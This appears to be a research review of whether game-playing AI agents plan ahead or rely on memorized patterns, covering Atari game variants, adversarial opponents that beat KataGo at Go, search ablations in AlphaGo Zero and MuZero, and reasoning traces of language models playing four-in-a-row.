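The network came last in a tournament against five weakened versions of Fairy-Stockfish, a program that can play chess variants. It won 31 of 250 games as White and 45 of 250 as Black. (The paper's text gives 76 wins as Black, but its table shows that this is the total for both colours.) It still made legal moves 96% of the time. Its Horde rating on Lichess was 1178, higher than 8.4% of players.

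Mészáros and colleagues point out that in Horde the network did better as Black, which has a new goal, than as White, which has an army of pawns and the usual goal. They say that as Black it learned that capturing pieces is an advantage. But capturing pieces is usually good in standard chess too, so an old habit also serves the new goal. Black also has a slight advantage in Horde, winning 52% of games on Lichess. The network's input doesn't state the goal, and the only clue is the missing white king. A fairer test would make an old habit harmful, for example by rewarding players for losing their pieces, and would use an agent that can be told the new goal.

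### Making Atari games easier

A changed game, like an unfamiliar chess position, may simply be harder. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* by making games easier. They could not edit the code of the Atari video games they used, so they overwrote values in the console's memory while a game was running. Their collection, HackAtari, contains more than 224 variations of over 33 games. Most simplify the game, and others change only colours or small details of the layout.

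The tested agents had learned only from the original games, mostly for 200 million frames each. The table gives typical scores for three common learning methods (DQN, PPO and IMPALA) before and after a change.

| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: the opponent stands still while the ball approaches the agent | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Freeway: the cars stop | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
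| Kangaroo: no monkeys or falling coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Frostbite: the ice floes line up and stay still | 5,431 → 198 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 |
| Boxing: the agent's boxer turns red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Space Invaders: the shields move three pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |

The drop in Pong is known to occur because the opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, and earlier research had found that agents judge the ball's height from that paddle instead of from the ball. When the paddle stops moving, the agent loses this cue and misses balls it could have returned.

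Freeway, in which the player guides a chicken across a busy road, shows why a simplification is better evidence of such shortcuts than a harder variant. If researchers doubled the speed of the cars and an agent's score fell from 27 to 10, the agent might have memorized a rhythm of steps that no longer fits the traffic, or it might have predicted the cars correctly and been too slow to get through. If the cars stop, an agent that predicts their positions has less to work out and should do at least as well as before. DQN's score fell from 27 to 0 when the cars stopped, and difficulty can't explain that. An agent could still cross the road, since IMPALA scored 35. However, it matters how the cars are stopped. In another version, with the cars stopped at the edge, PPO's score rose from 31 to 39.

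Blüml and colleagues tested whether the changes made the games harder for people in an online study with about 130 participants and 15 games. Each participant practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played a variation for 15. People's scores rose in 13 games, usually by a lot. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the variation added police cars, and clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where it changed the maze.

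IMPALA lost more than half its score in 10 of the same 15 games, and the other standard methods did worse. These losses are calculated after subtracting what random play would score in each version, because a change can make points easier or harder to get. A loss of 100% therefore means the agent does no better than random play.

The human participants all played the variation last, so some of their improvement may have come from practice. The agents also had far more time to settle into habits. They trained for 200 million frames, or about 926 hours of play at the console's normal speed, while the participants played for about half an hour before the change. Still, practice could hardly explain why people improved in games where agents fell to the level of random play.

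A large drop means that the agent saw the changed game incorrectly, predicted it incorrectly or pursued the wrong goal, but it doesn't show which. In Boxing, for example, the agents may have failed to recognize their own boxer. To investigate this, Blüml and colleagues also tested agents that receive the positions and types of objects instead of the raw picture. These agents coped with changes of colour, but most gameplay changes still caused large drops. The best of them, which chose actions with decision trees, lost less than 30% in 9 of the 15 games.

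In Kangaroo, agents may have learned the wrong goal. The player is a mother kangaroo who has to reach her joey but also earns points for punching monkeys, and Blüml and colleagues note that agents put fighting ahead of the rescue. An agent that planned how to find and punch monkeys would also score almost nothing once the monkeys were gone. Hubinger and colleagues imagined a similar agent, which pursues red objects instead of doors. Failure on a simplified game is therefore good evidence that an agent learned something other than the intended task, but weaker evidence that it doesn't plan.

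### How people approach a new game

Comparing an agent with people on a new game is informative only if we know how much people plan when they play new games. Collins, Zhang and colleagues studied this in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2026), with more than 1,000 participants and 121 board games, nearly all of them new to the players. The games were variants of tic-tac-toe with different boards, numbers of pieces per turn and ways to win. In some, the first player to complete a line lost.

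The Intuitive Gamer, a model of a beginner, looks only one move ahead. It rates each possible placement of a piece by how much it advances the player's own line and blocks the opponent's. It then picks a move at random, with better-rated moves more likely. To judge a game as a whole, the model simulates about six complete matches between two such players and counts the outcomes.

In one experiment, 238 people read the rules of games they had never played and estimated the chances of a first-player win and of a draw. The Intuitive Gamer explained 81% of the variation in the average estimates, which was as much as any model could, given how much people disagreed. A version that searched about five moves ahead with a better value function explained 65%, Monte Carlo tree search 60%, and a player that moved at random 47%.

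The model also predicted how people played. Collins and colleagues had 302 people play each other at 40 of the new games and tic-tac-toe, once per game. They then fitted a mixture of the one-move model, the five-move model and random play to people's choices, and the one-move model accounted for the largest share in 37 of the 41 games. It did less well in tic-tac-toe, which people already knew, and in some games where completing a line loses. When few squares were left, deeper models predicted people's moves about as well as the one-move model.

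By contrast, van Opheusden and colleagues used their model to estimate that most people look four to six moves ahead in four-in-a-row. Their participants had more practice, and planning depth rose with experience. The two models also differ, so the method may explain part of the gap.

An agent that matches people in their first game has therefore not shown that it can plan deeply, because one step of look-ahead and a sensible idea of the goal may be enough. To test deep planning, the human baseline should come from people who have practised, or from games where one-step look-ahead loses. Collins and colleagues caution that their games belong to a familiar family, so even beginners could bring some knowledge with them. They leave open whether people would think the same way about chess, Go or entirely unfamiliar kinds of game.

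### ARC-AGI-3, a test made of unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of hundreds of small turn-based games handmade by human designers. According to *Announcing ARC-AGI-3*, the player gets no instructions, rules or stated goals. It has to experiment to find out what its actions do and what counts as winning, then use what it has learned in later, harder levels. Strategies memorized from known games should help little, unless a new game works like an old one.

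The benchmark measures whether a player finishes and how many actions it needs. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the organization behind the test set the human baseline by having about 500 members of the public play the games. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it. The players were not chosen for their skill at puzzles, but the baseline is more demanding than the average person's performance because it leaves out those who failed the level. A human score of 100% means that people can solve every game in the set, not that every participant solved every game.

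At the launch in March 2026, the best AI models scored 0.26%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives slightly later scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. ARC Prize identified three common kinds of failure from 160 replays and the reasoning the models wrote as they played. In one, a model understood the immediate effect of its actions but was wrong about how the game worked as a whole. Such a model may plan and still fail, like the chess planner with the old rule for bishops.

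Scores then rose within months, partly because of a change in how the models kept track of what they had done. In the standard test setup, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the effect of letting GPT-5.6 keep its earlier reasoning and of condensing long conversations to fit in its memory. In one game where no leading model had got past the first level in the standard setup, GPT-5.6 solved all six levels.

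In September 2026, ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the benchmark in the standard setup and 99.9% with OpenAI's own memory features. With those features, it scored 96.7% even when its reasoning setting was "none", so memory made more difference than the amount of reasoning requested. At the maximum setting, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100% in December with the same memory features.

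Smaller systems have also made progress. Tufa Labs won a separate competition for freely available systems that run offline, with a score of 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026), by another entrant, describes agents that test guesses about a game's rules with short series of actions and save confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable programs in files. One version scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard. Frieder did not train the system's weights on the test games, so the system had to learn each game's rules while playing.

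### Separating planning from learning and exploration

ARC Prize says ARC-AGI-3 tests four abilities: exploring, building a model of the game, working out the goal, and planning how to reach it. Results differ with and without the memory features, so it also tests memory. You can't tell from a single score which of these abilities an agent lacks. If an agent has an independent 80% chance of succeeding at each of the four abilities and needs all of them, it solves about 41% of the games (0.8⁴). An agent that plans perfectly but learns enough about the game only 41% of the time gets the same score.

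A very low score is therefore weak evidence that an agent can't plan. A very high score is better evidence that it can, because the agent must have done everything the games require, but the games may not require much planning. A player who knows the rules might solve some levels by always taking the step that gets closest to the goal. Counting actions doesn't show whether an agent planned, since it can use fewer actions by exploring less as well as by planning better.

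GPT-6 Astra's notes are more direct evidence of planning. In them, the model recorded the positions of objects, the rules it had worked out, and ordered plans such as extending one mechanism, retracting another and then shortening the first. In another setup, the model could run its own programs, and it wrote search algorithms for individual games. For a maze with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then added programs for combat and moving patrols, and used another to check its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize stresses that these results reflect the model and its tools together, and that the human participants had no such tools. But an agent that writes and runs a search program is plainly planning, whatever happens inside its neural network.

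Experimenters could test an agent's abilities separately. They could give it the full rules and the goal before it starts. If its score then rises sharply, its main difficulty was discovering them. They could also stop a game and ask the agent what would happen after a particular action, which tests its model of the game without requiring a plan. To check whether written plans guide the agent's play, they could change one rule in its notes and see whether its next actions follow the altered rule.

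## Opponents trained to find blind spots

Researchers can train an opponent to beat one particular agent, so that the opponent finds the agent's mistakes by trial and error. They then don't have to guess how to change the rules or shuffle the pieces to expose a memorized strategy. The rules stay the same, and the positions are legal but rare. The agent helps create them with its own moves.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained opponents to find blind spots in KataGo, the strongest Go program then available to the public. Like AlphaZero, KataGo learns mainly by self-play and chooses its moves with Monte Carlo tree search.

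### Training against a frozen agent

Wang and colleagues trained a new program, the adversary, over about a million games, mostly against frozen copies of KataGo that could not learn. The adversary learned only from its own moves, because its task was to beat KataGo, not imitate it. When it searched, it used its own network to pick its moves and KataGo's network to predict the replies. It could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the weights.

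The adversary began with random weights, so it would have lost almost every game against the finished KataGo. It first trained against weak versions saved early in KataGo's training, and moved on to a stronger one whenever it won often enough. Once it could beat the latest network, it played against that network while KataGo's search was increased, up to 131,072 visits per move. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

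The adversary was a weak player overall. A novice on the research team beat it, and it had a beginner's rank after more than 2,300 games on a public server. Its wins therefore suggest a particular blind spot in the agent it defeated, rather than greater general skill.

An earlier adversary used a simpler trick, leading KataGo's network to pass while it was behind on the official count. The adversary could then end the game by passing too, because a game of Go ends when both players pass. It won 99.9% of its games against the network playing without search, but could no longer win once KataGo used 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and trained the adversary described above, which found a weakness that search reduces much less.

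### The loop that KataGo misjudges

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid. Adjacent stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the whole group.

The adversary begins by placing a small group that looks lost. KataGo surrounds it with stones that join into a ring, which Wang and colleagues call a cyclic group. Over about the next hundred moves, the adversary surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could usually save the ring by capturing the small group inside it, but it typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until just before it loses the ring and the game.

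| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the network's own choice), with the ban on early passing | 1,048 | 1,048 (100%) |
| 4,096, with the ban | 1,052 | 1,007 (95.7%) |
| 4,096, without the ban | 1,000 | 973 (97.3%) |
| 1 million, without the ban | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million, without the ban | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that with somewhat more than 128 visits, KataGo is already stronger than any person. With 10 million visits, one move takes over an hour on good consumer hardware.

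To check that the ring of stones itself misleads the network, researchers compared pairs of positions that differ by one or two stones. The ring is complete in one position and has a gap in the other, but the best moves, the safety of every group and the score are the same or nearly so. Many versions of KataGo's network still evaluated the two positions very differently. David Wu, who created KataGo, suspects that information about liberties travels around the ring from layer to layer and that the network counts the same liberties several times. His explanation is a hypothesis, but the paired positions are good evidence that the network responds to a shape that should make no difference.

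### Human players can use the method

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the attack by studying the adversary's games. Playing without a computer's help, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo bot on a public server, and won even after giving it a nine-stone head start. Pelrine also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when they searched with 100,000 visits per move. Other people have since used the method against several top programs.

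The trained adversary did much worse against programs it had not practised on, winning 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. But a person who understands the idea can adapt it to a new opponent, so the weakness is a type of position rather than one lucky sequence of moves.

### Defences and the attacks that followed

From December 2022, Wu had about 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games start from positions with loops. By May 2023, the original adversary lost all 400 games against a KataGo network using 1,600 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved networks, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

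Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences by training a new adversary against each.

| Defence | New adversary's wins at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|
| KataGo's own training on positions with loops, continued until May 2024 | 56% |
| Nine rounds in which an adversary and a defender took turns to train against each other | 42% |
| A new program with a transformer network | 78% |

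Tseng and colleagues used the transformer to test whether KataGo's convolutional network caused the weakness. Each layer of a convolutional network mostly combines information from neighbouring points, so it might struggle with a ring that stretches across the board. A transformer can relate any two points directly, but it lost too, so convolution can't be the whole explanation. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because an agent that only plays copies of itself may never meet an opponent that exploits its mistakes. However, their transformer had far less training than KataGo, and they acknowledge that a much deeper one might do better.

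The successful attacks in the table all used loops that differed in size, position or the stones inside them. These differences hardly matter to a person. Tseng and colleagues say that an amateur can avoid the traps virtually every time, usually by capturing the inner group first. The defended networks learned to handle the loops in their training but lost to variations. A strategy library would behave this way if it gained an entry for each kind of loop but no general method of counting liberties.

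A defence that stops an old adversary may not stop a new one. Tseng and colleagues' transformer lost only 2.5% of its games to the original adversary, at 512 visits, before they trained a new one against it. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that combines convolutional and transformer layers. In 720 games that began with a loop already on the board, the original adversary beat a purely convolutional network 70.44% of the time and the mixed one 23.91%. Ju, Wu and colleagues did not train a new adversary against the mixed network, so these results don't show how well it would resist one.

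At the end of 2025, *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still listed adversarial policies and ladders among the known imperfections of programs like AlphaZero. KataGo's public training run has since begun using transformer models, according to a September 2026 update from KataGo. Tseng and colleagues' results give little reason to think that this change is enough by itself to prevent adversarial attacks. Training a new adversary against the new networks would test whether it is.

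### Ladders: recognizing a shape or following a line

A much older weakness involves the ladder, one of the first tactics that Go players learn. Suppose a white stone has one liberty left. White extends to that point, which gives the stones two liberties. Black fills one, and White has to extend again. The stones zigzag diagonally across the board. If they reach the edge, White runs out of room and Black captures them all. If they run into another white stone, White usually escapes and Black's position is badly weakened.

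In Go, a ladder that works and one that fails can look the same at the start, and a single stone on the far side of the board can decide the outcome. A player who only recognizes the local shape can't tell whether the ladder works without following the sequence of moves. This takes little search because each side has only one sensible move at each turn, but reading a ladder of 40 moves means imagining 40 positions in a row. Facebook AI (2019) says ladders rely on anticipation more than many other sequences do.

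In *ELF OpenGo*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) at Facebook studied ladders with their own version of AlphaZero. An early model won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. But tests on 100 ladder positions throughout the main model's training showed that it learned ladders slowly and never mastered them. Raising the search from 1,600 to 6,400 visits generally helped, but mistakes remained. The researchers suspect that convolutional networks are badly suited to ladders and memorize specific situations instead.

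A simple calculation shows why the extra visits may help so little. Suppose 80% of the visits at each step continue the ladder and the rest try something else. After d moves, 1,600 × 0.8ᵈ visits are left, which falls to one at about 33 moves. With 6,400 visits, it falls to one at about 39 moves. Quadrupling the number of visits extends the search by only about six moves, so a long ladder can still end beyond it, and the program has to rely on the network's guess about the outcome.

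Ju and colleagues tested what the networks represent about ladders. They froze each network and trained a probe to read from it whether the defender would escape. The probe was right for 59.15% of ladders with the convolutional network and 80.01% with the mixed one. Half of the ladders ended in escape, but 50% is only a rough baseline for guessing because the probe could also give an unclear answer, which counted as wrong. The higher score shows that the mixed network holds more information about the outcome, but not that it follows the ladder move by move, since it could also learn to detect a friendly stone on the diagonal.

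KataGo avoids the problem because a hand-written routine works out how ladders end and passes the result to the network. KataGo's good play in ladders is therefore no evidence that the network can work them out itself.

### How a search inherits an error

KataGo runs an explicit search, so its defeats don't show that it can't plan. But it judges most lines with a learned value function, and the search can only be as good as those judgements until it reaches the capture itself.

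Suppose KataGo can save its ring or take territory elsewhere. The value function gives the saving move a 97% chance of winning and the territory move 99%, although the territory move loses the ring. If 1,000 visits explore the territory move and only 10 of them reach the capture, the average is (990 × 0.99 + 10 × 0) / 1,000, or about 98%, so KataGo takes the territory. With more visits, the search would follow the opponent's capturing line more often, and the average would eventually fall below 97%.

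The policy network can make this worse by giving a low probability to the moves that matter. Wang and colleagues examined six lost positions in which the capture came only three moves after KataGo's last chance to save the game. KataGo had chosen the wrong move in all six at 1,600 visits, and it did so again at 5,000. At 500,000 visits it chose correctly in five, and the sixth required more than a million. With 200 legal moves at every turn, trying every three-move line would take about 8 million visits, so the network's guidance saved surprisingly little work in the hardest position.

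The adversary also learned to set deeper traps. In 25 of its wins against KataGo at 10 million visits, the capture came an average of 8.36 moves after the last chance to avoid it. In 25 wins by an earlier version of the adversary, which had trained against opponents that searched less, the average was 6.36.

The network's losses when it played without search are better evidence of retrieval, because no separate search could have corrected its judgement. They are still not conclusive, since a network that looked ahead internally would also lose if it miscounted the liberties in the positions it predicted.

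### What to compare across search sizes

Win rates at different search sizes are hard to interpret. The adversary usually predicts KataGo's replies as if KataGo did not search, so its predictions become less accurate as KataGo searches more. KataGo might also win more often because it forms fewer loops, without judging them any better.

Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo had made the losing move at 1,600 visits and let it search longer. It found a winning move in two positions at 5,000 visits, five at 50,000, seven at 250,000 and eight at 500,000. This improvement shows that search contributed to its choice of moves. But in five positions from games that KataGo had lost at 1 million visits, it still chose a losing move after 1 billion.

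As a baseline, Tseng and colleagues measured how much extra search helps KataGo against a copy of itself with a fixed number of visits. KataGo needed more search to beat the strongest adversaries than to beat the copy. But another of their attacks won 81% of games when KataGo used 512 visits and only 4% when it used 4,096. Some learned errors evidently take much more search to correct than others.

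After these results, the serious errors still have two possible explanations. The traps may be too deep for the search, or the evaluation may be wrong specifically about loops. Wang and colleagues' pairs of positions, with and without a gap in the ring, could distinguish between the two, but they tested those pairs only on the network without search. The table gives the expected results if KataGo had to find the saving move in both positions of each pair, as the number of visits increases from one to several million.

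| Explanation | Complete ring | Ring with a gap |
|---|---|---|
| The search contributes nothing | Same move at every search size | Same move at every search size |
| The trap is too deep | Correct once the search reaches the capture | Correct at about the same number of visits |
| The search inherits an error about loops | Correct only after many more visits, if at all | Correct after few visits |

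Each position would need a saving move known for certain, and both positions in a pair would have to be the same distance from the capture. Exact solvers like those in *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* can find such moves for some problems. A further check would keep the number of visits fixed and give the network a correct count of the ring's liberties, much as KataGo's ladder routine gives it information about ladders. If the same search then found the saving move, the fault would lie in the evaluation.

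## Giving the agent more computation, or taking its search away

Varying the number of visits helped show where KataGo's errors came from, and the same method can test agents that nobody has trained an opponent to beat. Extra computation should help an agent that plans, especially on problems whose solutions are too long for a short search to reach, but it should do little for an agent that retrieves once it has found the best match.

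If the agent has a separate search program, experimenters can enlarge the search or switch it off. Otherwise, they can let the agent's network compute for longer before it acts.

### AlphaGo Zero with and without search

AlphaGo Zero, the predecessor of AlphaZero, learned Go entirely from self-play. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues measured its strength at 5,185 Elo with five seconds per move. When they switched off the search and played whichever move the network rated most probable, the rating fell to 3,055. By the Elo formula, the network alone would score on average about one point in 200,000 games against the full program.

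The network was still strong. Its rating was close to the 3,144 of AlphaGo Fan, an earlier program that used search and beat the European champion in 2015.

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo's network alone plays like a weak professional, at about 2,738 Elo. Searching 8 simulated continuations per move raises that rating by roughly 325 points, and searching 512 raises it by 1,762. Between those two sizes, each doubling of the search adds about 240 points. A gain per doubling, rather than per continuation, makes sense because the number of positions to search grows exponentially with depth.

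As with Leela's network, the ratings don't show whether the network on its own retrieves its moves or looks ahead internally.

### How training moves search into the network

AlphaGo Zero's network plays well alone because, like AlphaZero's, it trains to reproduce what the search finds. For each position in a self-play game, the program records the share of visits that the search gave to each move (π) and the eventual result of the game (z, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss). The network outputs its own probability for each move (p) and its own prediction of the result (v). Training adjusts the network to reduce

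(z − v)² − Σ π ln p

plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term shrinks as the network predicts results better, and the second as its move probabilities approach the search's.

Suppose the network gives an obvious capture a probability of 60% and a quiet move 5%. A search of 1,600 simulations finds that the capture loses, and spends 70% of its visits on the quiet move. The quiet move contributes −0.7 × ln 0.05 ≈ 2.1 to the quantity that training reduces. If the network raised the move's probability to 70%, the contribution would fall to 0.25. After enough such examples, the network gives the quiet move a high probability before any search, and the next search can start from that move and look further ahead.

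The original AlphaGo's policy network learned from human games and self-play, not by imitating a search. It reached only about 2,200 Elo when it played without search, according to *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (2026). AlphaGo Zero's network also had a better design, so imitating the search explains only part of the difference in strength. Some knowledge moves into the network slowly. ELF OpenGo was slow to learn ladders, and so was AlphaGo Zero, which surprised Silver and colleagues.

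Switching off the search therefore measures only how much it adds to what the network has already learned from search during training. Even if performance drops only slightly, the game may have required planning that took place during training.

### Where MuZero's search matters

In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) separated these uses of search in MuZero, which searches with a learned model. They trained agents on eight tasks. The table compares median scores on six of them for agents that searched during both training and testing and agents that searched only during training.

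| Task | Search when tested | No search when tested |
|---|---|---|
| Hero (an Atari game) | 29,917 | 29,970 |
| Minipacman | 310 | 300 |
| Ms. Pacman | 45,347 | 41,960 |
| Sokoban, share of puzzles solved | 97% | 85% |
| Go on a 9-by-9 board, share of games won | 72% | 40% |
| Acrobot (swinging up a jointed pendulum) | 620 | 203 |

Scores were scaled so that an untrained agent got 0 and the full MuZero got 100. Agents that used full search in training but none at test time had a median score of 90.3 across all eight tasks. Agents that looked only one step ahead in training, and also didn't search at test time, had a median of 46.7. Most of the benefit of search therefore came through training.

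In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, agents needed to learn from their searches to succeed. Agents that used a deep search to choose moves during training, but did not train the network to match the search results, solved no puzzles.

Hamrick and colleagues found that giving trained MuZero agents more search than they had used in training hardly helped. On every task except Go, the agents ran up to 625 simulations per move, compared with 10 to 50 in training. Scores improved slightly on Sokoban and Acrobot but fell on Minipacman, and the median across tasks dropped by 4.7 percentage points. One likely reason is that small errors in MuZero's learned model add up over a long sequence of simulated moves. Replacing the model with a perfect simulator helped, but typically by only about 2 points.

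Hamrick and colleagues also replaced the tree search with a breadth-first search, which tries every move instead of focusing on those the network recommends. The agents then did far worse than with no search at all, even with the perfect simulator. The value function had been trained mostly on sensible moves, so its estimates were inaccurate for positions that followed strange ones. An agent can therefore plan before every move and gain nothing from extra time because its predictions or position evaluations are too inaccurate.

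### An exchange rate between training and search

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how much search a given amount of training can replace. He used Hex, in which two players take turns placing pieces and try to connect opposite sides of the board. He trained about 200 networks using AlphaZero's method, always searching 64 positions per move, and then tested networks on the 9-by-9 board with searches of 1 to 512 positions.

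Training an agent with ten times as much computation reduced the computation it needed during play by a factor of about 15. If an agent needs 300 units of computation per move to reach a certain strength, one trained with ten times as much computation needs about 20 units, and one trained with a hundred times as much needs just over one. More training can't reduce the search any further once it covers only a single position, because the agent is then relying on the network's own choice.

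Jones had expected play to need much less computation than training, and was surprised that computation in one could so easily replace computation in the other. He attributes this to search having to improve the choice in only one position, while training has to improve it in all of them. Hubinger and colleagues' toy model of learned search relies on the same difference.

Because training and search can substitute for each other, two equally strong agents may rely on them in very different proportions. An evaluator can find out how much each contributes by removing the search, if it is a separate component.

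### A network that computes in rounds

Guez and colleagues designed a network called a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC, which has room to compute for longer but has no search program or model of the game. Each layer has a memory laid out as a grid, like the puzzle, and updates every square's memory from the squares around it. The main version, DRC(3,3), stacks three such layers and runs the whole stack three times before each action, so information passes through nine layers in sequence. The memory carries over to the next action, so the network can continue an unfinished computation.

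DRC(3,3) learned Sokoban through model-free reinforcement learning. In Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull, so a box pushed into the wrong corner stays there and makes the puzzle unsolvable. After a billion steps of training, DRC(3,3) solved 99% of new levels from the basic set. An ordinary deep network without memory solved 96%, and an agent designed to run simulated continuations solved 84%.

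Guez and colleagues tested the effect of extra computation by making trained networks do nothing for up to ten steps at the start of a level. The puzzle did not change during these steps, but the networks kept updating their memory. The extra steps raised success on medium-difficulty levels by about 5%. A simpler recurrent network, whose memory was not a grid, did not improve.

An explicit search still found solutions that the networks missed. A larger DRC solved 80% of the hardest levels in under 48 minutes of computing. A tree search guided by a small DRC solved 94% of them but took 10 hours.

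### What the thinking steps change

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own DRC(3,3) network for *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. Giving it six thinking steps raised its success rate on medium levels by 4.7%, but the rate declined slightly with more than 16 steps. The levels it could solve only with more thinking steps tended to require more moves, as expected if it used the extra steps to plan.

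The network's mistakes also suggest that it plans ahead. In levels that it solved only with thinking steps, the network put its first box on a target about four steps too early when it had none. In one such level, it moved one box aside and then pushed a second towards its target, which blocked the path of a third. With thinking steps, it pushed the second box onto its target first and left room for the others. The early push earns an immediate reward, so a network that responds to familiar arrangements would tend to make it. Avoiding it requires some sensitivity to what comes later.

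Taufeeque and colleagues measured how hard each level is for a conventional search by counting the positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, examined while solving it. They found no relation between this count and the number of thinking steps the network needed. The network may therefore look ahead without searching, by extending and repairing one plan instead of comparing many.

### Pacing before a decision

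DRC(3,3) sometimes walks in a circle and returns to where it started without touching a box. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the network learned to do this, despite a small penalty for every step, because the extra steps give it time to compute before making a move it can't undo.

Most of the 13,702 pacing cycles recorded on medium levels began within the first five steps, when a wrong push does the most damage. Giving the agent six thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of these early cycles. In another test, the agent was stopped just before it began to pace and given as many thinking steps as the cycle would have taken. In at least 60% of levels, it then followed the same path it had originally taken after pacing for 30 steps or more. When the network was retrained with a "do nothing" action that carried a smaller penalty than moving, it replaced much of its pacing with waiting,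 but the total time it spent on the two stayed about the same.

Some of the cycles are probably accidents, but training would tend to eliminate a habit that used up steps without any benefit. The 4.7% gain also understates how much the network depends on extra computation, because the agent was already getting some by pacing when it had no added thinking steps.

Extra time did not help with every long problem. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the network's output layers so that it could run on larger grids, then tested it on levels with one long zigzag route. The agent solved every level up to 15 by 15 squares and failed on all the larger ones, however many thinking steps it had. A general route-finding method would only have needed more steps. The network seems to have learned a method that works within a limited range, unless the new output layers caused the failure.

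The test can't be applied to networks with no memory and a fixed number of layers, such as the chess networks of Ruoss and colleagues, because their computation ends after one pass.

### Written reasoning as extra computation

A language model also passes each token through a fixed number of layers, but it can build on what it has already written. Written reasoning therefore works as extra computation, and many models have a reasoning-effort setting that controls how much they write before answering.

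Models usually play better at higher effort settings. In *LLM Chess* (2025), models played against an opponent that moved at random, and raising the effort from low to high improved their results by up to 20%. When OpenAI's o4-mini went from low to medium effort, its blunder rate fell from 11.2% to 4.2% of moves, and the rate at which it found Stockfish's best move rose from 10.8% to 19.5%. These rates aren't directly comparable, because a player that makes better moves also reaches different positions. Pleiss and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same positions at both settings, and GPT-5 still improved.

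Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, asked what the extra writing contributes. They held a four-in-a-row tournament among 27 language models. Van Opheusden and colleagues had used the same game to measure people's planning depth. For the 14 models whose full reasoning was available, they used GPT-5 to convert the text before each move into a tree of the moves it mentioned. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, played at both medium and high effort. At high effort, its reasoning produced larger trees and it won more games. Nothing else had changed, so the extra computation must have caused the improvement.

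The improvement did not seem to come from looking further ahead. On average, the models' longest lines were 1 to 3.5 moves deep, compared with an estimated 4 to 6 for people, though the two estimates come from different methods. Models that considered more first moves won more often, and once Chen and colleagues accounted for that, depth made no detectable difference.

Chen and colleagues then tested whether the models used the deeper parts of their trees. Suppose a model writes that move A creates a strong threat, worth 3 points, but that the opponent's reply leaves it with −2. Move B is worth 1 point at first and 0 after the reply. A player who uses the whole tree chooses B, while a player who judges only the position right after its own move chooses A. They fitted both rules to the models' choices, and the short-sighted rule predicted them better for every model. When only one rule correctly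 predicted the model's choice, it was the short-sighted rule 1,236 times and the full-tree rule 512 times.

This kind of fit can't show what caused a choice, so Chen and colleagues also deleted parts of the written analysis from three models' reasoning and had the models choose again.

| Text deleted | Turns on which the move changed |
|---|---|
| The final decision | 0.0% to 2.1% |
| The final decision and all analysis of the main rejected move | 0.0% to 1.2% |
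| The final decision and all analysis of the chosen move | 32.0% to 60.2% |
| The final decision and only the deeper analysis of the chosen move | 2.5% to 4.5% |

The written analysis clearly affected the move, but the part about later moves hardly mattered. When all analysis of the chosen move was removed, the models still chose the same move in 40% to 68% of turns. In those cases, the introductory remarks, which describe the board and list threats, may have been enough to determine the move, or the models may have favored it before writing anything.

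The experiment may not remove all the effects of deeper analysis. A model may work through a long line of moves and then write "this move is safe" in a paragraph about the first move. That verdict could remain after the line itself is deleted. Chen and colleagues also had to leave out the tournament's closed models, such as GPT-5, because their developers release only summaries of the reasoning.

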